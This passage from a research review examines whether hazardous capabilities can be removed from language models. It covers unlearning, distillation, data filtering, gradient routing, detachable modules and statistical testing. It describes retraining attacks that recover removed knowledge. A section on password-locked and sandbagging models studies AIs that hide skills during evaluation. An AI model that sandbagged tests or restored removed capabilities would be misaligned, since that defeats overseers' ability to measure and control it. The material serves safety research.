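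CIR accounts for most of the effect. MCU alone lowered the final score by less than 4 points. MCU's contribution is clearer in a comparison of two models that both scored about 24 before retraining. Retraining raised the score to 38.9 for the model with CIR alone and to 32.6 for the model with both methods. Removing 32 random directions instead of the top 32 gave a final score of 37.6, which suggests that the choice of directions matters.

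In Xiao and colleagues' full results, MLP Breaking with CIR and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) did even better on the security questions, ending at 28.5, or about 11% of the above-chance score. The version with MCU was ahead on biology and on dates. SAM looks for weights whose neighbours give similar results, so that small changes have little effect. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) says this might help because ordinary NPO leaves a model where slight changes to the weights are enough to reverse the unlearning. However, SAM made no difference to NPO on the security questions in Xiao and colleagues' results.

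These small gaps are weak evidence. V had only about 41 of the security questions, so one question moving from a blind guess to certainty would raise the score by almost two points. The difference between 28.5 and 31.6 could come from two questions.

### What a larger attack might recover

The attack that produced the 31.6 figure made 100 passes over about 160 questions. At 200 tokens per question, that is around 3 million tokens, nearly all of them repeats. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with 300 million tokens of text on the subject. A well-funded attacker with the weights would be closer to the attack by O'Brien and colleagues.

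More data would probably help the attacker. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), which proposes a different repair, found on TOFU that recovery rose with the share of the target data in the attacker's training set, with or without the repair. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a learning rate (the size of each training step) that is too small recovers nothing, while one that is too large destroys the model. Its strongest attack mixed forgotten and retained material. A failed attack at one setting is therefore poor evidence that attacks at other settings would fail.

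More steps might also help the attacker, though the theory is less clear here. By the formula above, a long enough attack reverses the change in every direction. Xiao and colleagues argue that this won't happen in practice for the low-variance directions, because they encode details of individual texts, so different training examples push them in different ways and the effects cancel out. This argument is reasonable when the attacker has only related facts. It doesn't hold for an attacker who has the forgotten facts themselves, but such an attacker could teach them to any model.

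They also tried an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. After this attack, the combination with MCU scored 28.7 on the security questions, lower than after ordinary retraining. They describe this as a stronger threat, but it evidently wasn't more effective here. Anyone who had the original model would also just use it instead. They did not test jailbreak prompts or quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory and can sometimes restore forgotten knowledge.

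The 20% could also be too high. Sondej and Yang found that an attack raised accuracy on 21 of 28 security questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of those 21, compared with 14% of the other seven. Retraining on T may teach a model how such tests work, which would raise its score on V even if it had no hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger measured something similar by retraining a model on invented birthdays it had never seen. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, almost the same as the 31.6% here, although the questions were different.

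Settling this would require running the same attack on a reference model. If the reference model also reached about 31, the unlearned model would have passed this particular test of removal. If it stayed at 25, a fifth of the knowledge would remain in the unlearned model.

These experiments also covered only 100 to 200 facts per subject, and Sondej and Yang estimate that real protection would require unlearning orders of magnitude more. They say that existing collections of hazardous text contain mostly harmless material, that better ones would take experts a great deal of work, and that publishing them would be dangerous. Other languages add to the task. In their comparison of weight changes, the effect of unlearning the Paris sentence in English was about half as strong in German and Spanish, 16% as strong in Russian and 4% as strong in Portuguese.

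Removing more facts also risks more side effects. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that unlearning one person or brand can damage the model's knowledge of another that seems unrelated, if the network represents the two in overlapping ways. A developer who checked only the requested deletions would miss this damage.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

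Lee and colleagues instead abandon the old weights and use distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. If the teacher never shows a capability, the student has nothing to learn it from.

Their first experiment tested how much the starting weights matter. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained two students to copy the reference model's outputs. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the reference model.

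Next, they trained all three on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned at about the same speed as the reference model. The two students therefore differed greatly in how much Korean they had retained, even though their outputs had been practically the same. This confirms that matching a reference model's outputs does not guarantee removal.

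In practice a developer has no reference model to copy. Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher instead and got similar results. Students that started from random weights were much harder to retrain than the unlearned models they copied, and in some cases nearly as hard as a model trained on filtered data. The researchers repeated the experiment with a model trained to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

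A student model can only be as good as the teacher it learns from. RMU worked poorly on the arithmetic task: it kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and left 6.8% on multiplication and division. Another method, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the forgotten material, kept 80% and left 1.3%. The student trained from the RMU model was less resistant to retraining than the other method's student.

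Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model partway and then repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO. The damaged weights are

θ_new = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch. A higher α made the student harder to retrain but also lengthened the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computation.

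Those results come from small models and artificial tasks. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, and shrank each weight by a quarter without adding noise. This made the model more resistant to seven kinds of relearning attack, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and other methods offered a similar balance between safety and general performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair, since they distilled on text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. That is plausible, but properly repairing a large model would take far more computation than their experiment.

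The method needs 60 to 80% of the computation of a new pretraining run, which weakens the original argument for unlearning as a quick fix for problems found after release. It makes more sense for a developer who was going to distil the model anyway, because unlearning the teacher first adds little computation. The method also avoids labelling the whole training set. A developer who can label the data and is about to train a new model anyway could instead filter out the hazardous material before training.

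## The view that a capability must be kept out or kept separate during training

Distilling an unlearned model into random weights made the forgotten skills hard to relearn, mainly because the new weights had never held them. A developer can apply the same idea from the start by never teaching the model the capability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the main argument for this approach, which is that pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and that a capability is extremely hard to remove once it exists.

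The developer can filter the relevant material out of the training data, or can train on it but confine what the model learns from it to detachable weights. Detachable weights are more attractive when some users need the capability, because filtering denies it to everyone.

### Filtering the training data

The best-known evidence for leaving material out comes from the models with 6.9 billion weights that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch. Their filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of terms that a language model drew from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, go straight into the training data. The rest go to a classifier that estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous. The classifier should keep a leaflet that tells people to cover their coughs, even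 though it mentions pathogens, and remove a description of how to create one. Because the classifier is small and processes few documents, it used less than 1% as much computation as training did.

Training had a main phase of 500 billion tokens and a final phase of 50 billion, which had more high-quality and specialised text. The team tried two versions of the filter. The strong filter deleted every document that the word list caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final phase. The weak filter made the same deletions in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase and deleted about 5% of documents there. Neither version caused any apparent loss of performance outside biology.

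For comparison, the team also tried circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations when an unwanted subject comes up. It did about as well as filtering on ordinary tests and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. Retraining on harmless text from Wikipedia quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. The filtered models also withstood the deliberate attack described earlier more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards did.

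That attack is still cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one run takes about 10 hours on a single H200 chip and costs roughly $50. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting the data, because collecting good texts could cost tens of thousands of dollars and would require expert help.

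Teaching a model of this size something new is cheap for anyone who already has the right texts, so the low price doesn't mean that filtering failed to remove the capability.

### Where filtering has held up and where it has not

Rathi and Radford tested filtering on medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They filtered single tokens as well as whole documents, because a mostly harmless document may contain one hazardous passage. In one version, the model reads the whole text but learns nothing from the flagged tokens. It minimises

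L = −Σ m_t log p(x_t | earlier tokens),

where m_t is 0 if the classifier flags token x_t and 1 otherwise. A stricter version also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

With the stricter version of token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. After both kinds of filtering, the models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did as well on subjects unrelated to medicine as they did without filtering. One filtered model wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, as expected for a subject so close to medicine.

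They found document filtering less resistant to retraining than O'Brien and colleagues did. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical performance after the stricter token filtering as after RMU, the unlearning method discussed earlier, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Filtering's advantage over unlearning evidently depends a good deal on the filter and the subject.

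Biological models are a harder case. They learn from protein or genome sequences, and their developers usually publish the weights. Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as the preferred safeguard in this field. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) sets out tests of whether retraining Evo 2 on such viruses restores its ability to model their sequences and predict mutation effects and virulence. The tests use the model's hidden layers as well as its outputs. But nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much ability the filter removed.

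Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without viral proteins in the training data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained only 36% of the unfiltered models' improvement at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% of the improvement for other proteins. The effect varied widely between viruses. At 3 billion weights, filtering reduced the agreement between the model's ranking of mutations and laboratory results by 0.34 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It reduced agreement by only 0.02 for the influenza family, so a developer who looked only at the average would wrongly think the filter protected against influenza too.

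Retraining on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance and cost at most $79 in computing time, even for the largest model. Most viral sequences are public, so the data needed for retraining is not scarce. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard for such models, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. But they also found that a model needs data from a viral family to perform well on it, so restricting data from a few dangerous families might be enough.

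Filtering also works poorly against tendencies, as opposed to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that a model learns an exact fact from a few documents but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply from almost anywhere in its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

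According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers do some filtering, but it is often basic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for sexually explicit content and personal data, and leaves detection of individual harms to future work.

### Steering what a model learns into chosen weights

A filter removes only the material it detects. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, a few contained stray French phrases, and users could later get some basic French out of the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) also describes the opposite error, removing harmless text. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built can catch 98% of hazardous documents, but at that setting more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. A developer therefore has to choose between leaving hazardous text in and discarding useful text.

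Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, offers a way to keep all the text. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. In its simplest form, the rule for a weight w is

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss on the example and η is the size of the step. Gradient routing multiplies the change by a number that depends on the example's label and the weight's location. If that number is 0, the example can't change the weight. Hazardous examples then leave their mark mostly on a reserved part of the network, which the developer sets to 0 after training.

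Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It treats examples in three ways.

| Example | Weights the model uses | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Only the reserved weights |
| Labelled as harmless | All except the reserved weights | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The treatment of harmless examples teaches the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. Unlabelled examples can change any weight, but once labelled examples have made the reserved weights good at a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to change those weights most. This effect, which researchers call absorption, reduces the risk from hazardous text that nobody recognised. Shilov and colleagues confirmed it by measuring how strongly different texts changed each part of the network.

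They first trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted capability. In one run, they hid the labels on 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas all of it would have leaked with filtering. Leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

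The more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights, with biology as the unwanted subject. SGTM removed more biology than a filter that deleted biology articles, and more than a stricter filter that also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It also kept more of those neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter. It needed about 5% more computation for the same general performance. Retraining restored the biology after 92 million tokens with either SGTM or the stricter filter, 85 million with the weaker filter and 13 million with RMU.

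The SGTM model's slightly lower general ability may explain some of that resistance. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a partly trained model of equal general ability, taken from the weaker-filter run, the two retraining curves converged in the later stages. The models were also far too small for a test such as WMDP to be meaningful, so the team measured only how well they predicted text. Biology made up almost 4% of the training tokens, probably a much larger share than a truly dangerous subject would.

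### A model with detachable modules

A developer who wants to serve several groups of users with filtering has to train a separate model for each. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to get the same result from one training run. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small networks to each layer of a language model, one for each dual-use subject. The large network that was already in the layer becomes the core. If x is the input to the layer and E_i is the i-th network, the output is

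h = Σ m_i · E_i(x), where each m_i is 0 or 1.

The core is E₁, and m₁ is always 1. The other switches depend on the user. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a virologist might get m = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the public (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Four modules allow 16 combinations. The developer sets every switch, unlike in a mixture-of-experts model.

The label on each batch of training data decides which parts run and which change:

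- On a general batch, the core runs and learns. With a probability called core robustness, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core gets used to working with modules switched on.
- On a virology batch, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns. The core learns only with a probability called auxiliary spread.

A higher auxiliary spread improves the whole model, because the core benefits from the specialist text, but it also puts more of the specialist subject into the core. Roland and colleagues set auxiliary spread to 0.5 and core robustness to 0.2 in the experiments on real data.

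They report results as a compute ratio. Let L(s) be the loss of an ordinary model on some subject after s steps of training, fitted with the curve L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α). Running the curve backwards turns any loss into a number of steps. The compute ratio is

CR = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model).

If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and the tested model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary one did at step 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. Developers want a ratio near 1 for the subjects they keep and as low as possible for the others. A ratio well below 1 can mean only a small difference in loss, because loss falls slowly late in training. If α were 0.1 and s₀ negligible, a model with a ratio of 0.6 would have a loss only 5% higher than the ordinary model's.

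The smallest experiment used two million children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million weights. Four of the topics had their own modules. The table compares GRAM with filtering, MaxEnt (an unlearning method) and FT-LoRA. FT-LoRA trains a model on general data alone, freezes it, and then adds a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, for each topic.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
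|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The team also gave the models the start of a story in which a boy wakes to a whirring noise outside his home. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, but had the boy find tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

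Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens for each of the four dual-use subjects. GRAM again came close to filtering on every measure, while filtering needed a separate training run for each of the five versions of the model. To test whether the removed subjects would return, the team retrained each model on about 0.5 million tokens of the missing subject, with up to 200 passes over the same text. Retraining reversed most of MaxEnt's effect, but GRAM and FT-LoRA resisted it about as well as filtering did. GRAM also kept its performance when several modules were on at once, whereas FT-LoRA generally got worse with more than one adapter.

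Across models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, all three methods removed the capability more thoroughly as size increased, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. Resistance to retraining also improved, but partly because the retraining sample stayed at 0.5 million tokens while the training data grew. That sample was about 20% of what an ordinary model would have seen on the subject at the smallest size, and about 0.2% at the largest. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues say their test represents a limited attacker and that a stronger one should be expected to recover some of the capability, even from a filtered model.

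GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appears when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels in the training data for a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and FT-LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general text and learn from it. GRAM trained the core and all the modules together on it. With all the modules removed, GRAM's compute ratio on the dual-use subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly below the 0.99 for filtering. Absorption probably explains GRAM's advantage, but they have not tested this directly.

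They chose which labels to hide without regard to content, which makes absorption easier. A real classifier tends to miss the texts that least resemble its examples, and a module may also be least likely to absorb those texts.

### How far a detachable module resembles deactivated code

GRAM has a separate component with a switch, which an ordinary neural network lacks. The switch does the same job as the pin that enables the terrain overlay. An engineer can read the code that sets m_i, confirm that a module with m_i = 0 contributes nothing to the output, and test the code with damaged or missing settings. Testing those settings matters because Roland and colleagues found that a value between 0 and 1 restores part of the capability. The developer can also delete the module before publishing the weights, which leaves an attacker no switch to turn back on.

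All of this evidence is about the module, but the developer also has to show that the capability is only in the module, and reading the code can't establish that. With auxiliary spread at 0.5, about half of the labelled virology batches changed the core by design. In the experiments with stories, raising auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 increased the compute ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, or from 0.78 to 0.97 after retraining. The core can also learn from virology text that isn't labelled as virology. Roland and colleagues labelled whole datasets, so anything about viruses in their educational web pages presumably counted as general text.

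Avionics programmers write code for an overlay after the requirement defines what it does, so the link between function and code exists from the start. In GRAM, the developer decides which text should change which weights and then measures where the ability ended up.

The developer could make part of this claim checkable by setting auxiliary spread and core robustness both to 0. The core would then learn only from general batches, with no influence from any module, and removing the modules would leave the same kind of model that filtering produces. An inspector could confirm this from the training code and records without testing the model's knowledge of viruses. FT-LoRA already works this way, since its frozen base never trains on the labelled dual-use text. It is therefore easier to argue for than GRAM, although GRAM copes better with missing labels. With either method, an inspector could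 not tell from the records whether hazardous text had been labelled as general.

With separation this strict, users permitted to use a module would get a model that is worse at everything else. In the story experiments, with core robustness at 0, the core's compute ratio was 0.98 by itself but fell to 0.87 when a module was on.

### Restricting a layer while the model runs

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, propose a switch for models that already exist. They borrow the security principle of least privilege, under which each request gets only the access it needs. Their method limits the rank of a layer, which is the number of independent directions in its output. It rewrites the layer's table of weights as a sum of simple pieces,

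W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g,

where each b is a column of numbers and each a is a row. The deployer chooses g for each request. A low g uses only the first few pieces, and the maximum restores the full layer. Simply cutting pieces off a finished model ruins it, so the team fine-tunes the pieces at many values of g.

To test whether a low rank removes an ability or only hides it, they trained Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, to judge whether sequences of brackets are balanced. They then told it to refuse and write a poem about the moon instead. At ranks of 512 and above, the model no longer gave the answer, but a linear probe could still read it from the last layer's activations almost as accurately as the model had answered before. At ranks of 64 and below, both the probe and the model when asked normally did little better than chance.

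Rauba and colleagues conclude that a low rank truly suppresses the capacity. The experiment supports this for the computation at that setting, at least for information a linear probe can read. However, the missing pieces are still in memory and raising g brings them back, so the capability is suppressed, not removed, in the sense used here. The team also warns that adaptive prompts or fine-tuning might recover suppressed capabilities.

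A low rank also weakens the layer in general. To target a subject, the team searched a small model and found several combinations of layers and ranks that lowered its scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, while preserving its scores in other subjects. But they did not run the probe on those models, so the evidence that an ability is gone comes from the work on brackets, while the evidence that the method can be selective comes from the work on chemistry.

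The rule for choosing g would also have to change. The team's adaptive rules start with a low rank and raise it when the model is uncertain, so a difficult question about a pathogen would get more of the model's capacity than an easy one. A secure rule would have to depend on who is asking or what the request is for, which classifiers already judge imperfectly.

### Objections to acting during training

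Dangerous knowledge often overlaps with knowledge that people want, and Roland and colleagues accept that no method may exist for separating the two cleanly in such cases. Modules reduce the problem, because a developer can give a vetted vaccine researcher the virology module and withhold it from the public. They help less with a skill that isn't learned from a distinct set of texts. Claude Mythos Preview's attacks on software, for example, relied on general coding and reasoning, which nobody could have confined to a module without crippling the model. The GRAM team trained its cybersecurity module on research papers about security, networks and operating systems, and measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could attack a computer.

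Filtered models can still use facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the abstract of the relevant paper. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the supplied text, but this defence failed when an attacker also retrained the model. A model that can search the web could find such text itself, although the provider of a hosted model can restrict what its search tool returns. With open weights, filtering protects mainly against people who can't find the right text or wouldn't recognise it, and the model may still help them understand it once they have it.

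It is less clear whether a capable model could work out the missing knowledge from what remains. In one small example, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, and its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained. In the experiments on medicine, proteins and dual-use papers, filtering had a larger effect on the unwanted subject as model size grew. If larger models could easily fill in what they had missed, the effect should have shrunk. But none of these models could reason through a long problem as the leading models of 2026 can, and that ability would matter most for working out missing knowledge.

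The small scale of the experiments weakens all of these results. The largest models had 6.9 billion weights for filtering, 5 billion for GRAM and 254 million for SGTM. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at their two largest sizes, and a change in their training procedure distorted the 5-billion-weight GRAM model's result for the subject it was meant to keep. Findings also conflict on how model size affects the amount of retraining an attack needs. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues, who gave every model the same amount of training data, found that larger models needed more.

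Developers train a model further before they release it, and this could undo the separation. There is some evidence that filtering survives further training. Rathi and Radford trained their largest filtered models to hold conversations, and the models still answered medical questions badly. Models filtered by token removal could also learn to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model, probably because telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones is easy. Roland and colleagues do not know whether teaching a GRAM model to follow instructions would strengthen or weaken the boundary between its core and modules. A developer would also have to filter or label the data for every later stage of training. For example, fine-tuning a filtered model on an unfiltered model's answers could teach it what the filter had kept out.

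## Can tests or proofs establish that a capability is absent?

A developer who has filtered out, unlearned or detached a capability still has to convince others that it is gone. Most of the evidence so far consists of failed attempts to restore the capability. Supporters of unlearning and filtering rely on this evidence, while sceptics doubt that it can ever be enough.

### What a failed attempt shows

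A single good answer can prove that a model has a capability, but repeated failures can't prove that the capability is absent, because a better prompt might elicit it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) considers only reasonable prompts, meaning ones that don't supply the capability themselves. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French like a professional, but it couldn't include a French dictionary.

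Researchers built password-locked models to find out how well testers can uncover a hidden skill. Such a model performs well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. The researchers can use the password to confirm that the skill is there, then try to recover it without the password.

Fine-tuning usually brought back the locked skills. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject often brought back skills in other subjects too. When the researchers could only mark the model's own answers right or wrong, reinforcement learning recovered most of the skill in programming. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model's answers were so poor that there was little to reward.

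One example cannot teach a model to program, so the skill must have stayed in the weights. In this report's terms, a password suppresses a capability without removing it.

Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations is now the most widely adopted way to recover a hidden skill, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) instead changed the activations of eleven password-locked models without changing their weights. This recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. The same method recovered nothing useful from a model that had also gone through circuit breaking, so a tester who used only this method would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the skill.

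Recovering a hidden skill is easier than recognising that a model is hiding one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which sandbagged, and asked another team to identify them. Using prompts and probes, the second team classified one model correctly. When it could also train the models, it got two right. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but demonstrations from a different test, on which the models weren't sandbagging, did not. Training on the single correct answer sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

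Greenblatt's and Taylor's teams both warn that the models in these studies may also be easier to unlock than a model that hides a skill for other reasons. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that kept withholding a skill despite prompting and short fine-tuning, and stopped only after longer training.

A developer who reports only failed prompts has therefore shown little about whether a capability is absent. Failed fine-tuning is much better evidence of absence, provided the testers had good demonstrations of the task and trained the model for long enough. They may lack such demonstrations if the model's skill exceeds their own. If the skill does appear after long training, they need a reference model to tell whether the training revealed it or taught it.

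### How many clean results are enough

Suppose testers draw n prompts independently from the kind that users will send, and none produces a harmful answer. If each prompt has a probability p of producing one, the probability of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves a 5% chance of this satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3 and, for small p, p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean results, the testers can be 95% confident that the rate of unwanted results is below one in 1,000. To be as confident that it is below one in a billion, they need 3 billion clean results. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people, but warns that seeing no events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless.

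At NASA, Butler and Finelli made a related calculation for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight should fail on average once in 10 billion hours. A single failure would take about 1.14 million years to observe with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. This is partly why avionics certification doesn't rely on a measured failure rate.

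Language models are easier to test in bulk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so a large provider could in principle run 3 billion tests. Each answer would then have to be graded. A grader that flagged one harmless answer in a million would raise 3,000 false alarms, and one that missed half of the harmful answers would double the upper limit that the tests could place on the rate of harmful answers.

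Even a failure rate of one in a billion may be too high. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At a billion queries a day, a model with that rate would give about one harmful answer a day.

Jones and colleagues learn more from each test by measuring how probable a harmful answer was, even if the model didn't give one. They found that the probability for the worst prompt in a sample grows in a regular way as the sample gets larger. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and they assume it will shrink by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase. They would then forecast about 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻³·⁴ for the worst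 of 100,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to save effort. As the model writes, the method shifts sampling towards partial answers that seem likely to end in the rare event.

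### When an attacker chooses the prompts

The 3/n rule limits the average failure rate over prompts like those in the test. It doesn't limit the rate for any particular prompt, and an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a model reveals a hidden skill when the prompt contains a password of ten tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Ten random tokens would match the password about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Three billion random prompts would almost certainly fail to reveal the skill, but anyone who knew the password would succeed every time. The Hindi filler text that defeated the unlearning method ELM worked much like such a password, although nobody had planted it.

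Jones and colleagues therefore limit their forecasts to attackers who don't adapt, and assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that jailbreaks can significantly increase the rate of failures that looked negligible.

Even without an attacker, repeated failure on a long task also doesn't prove that a capability is absent. Testers often divide a dangerous task into stages, start an AI agent at the beginning of each stage, and record whether it completes that stage. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate that if an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages, its success rate could still be as high as about 8.8% per stage, at 97.5% confidence.

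If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. The probability of that from any given start is 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. The chance of finishing the task then stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and based on the same 40 failures, the chance stays below 1% for only 10 attempts.

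Both figures assume that the agent's chance of success at a stage is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test can't check this assumption, which would be false for a model that sandbagged during testing.

### A proposal for statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate, based on sampling, that regulators could use. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure rate and the range of input variations the system must handle. The developer would then show by sampling that the system stays below that rate, which would not require access to the weights.

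Their tool, RoMA, makes many small random changes to one input and records the model's confidence in its most likely wrong answer each time. It checks whether these confidences follow a normal distribution, rescaling them if necessary, and uses that distribution to calculate how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold. A companion tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a sample of inputs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

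The normal curve allows a small sample to support a claim about very rare events. If the threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, the curve gives a probability of about one in a billion, even if no result in the sample came close to the threshold. The claim therefore depends on the shape of a part of the curve that nobody has observed. When the changes are typing errors, language models' confidences often fail the check for normality, and Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee then lapses. They say the estimates can still be accurate, and cite an exhaustive check in which RoMA came within 0.17 percentage points of the true value. That error is small for a model that was right about 94% of the time, but it is 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion limit.

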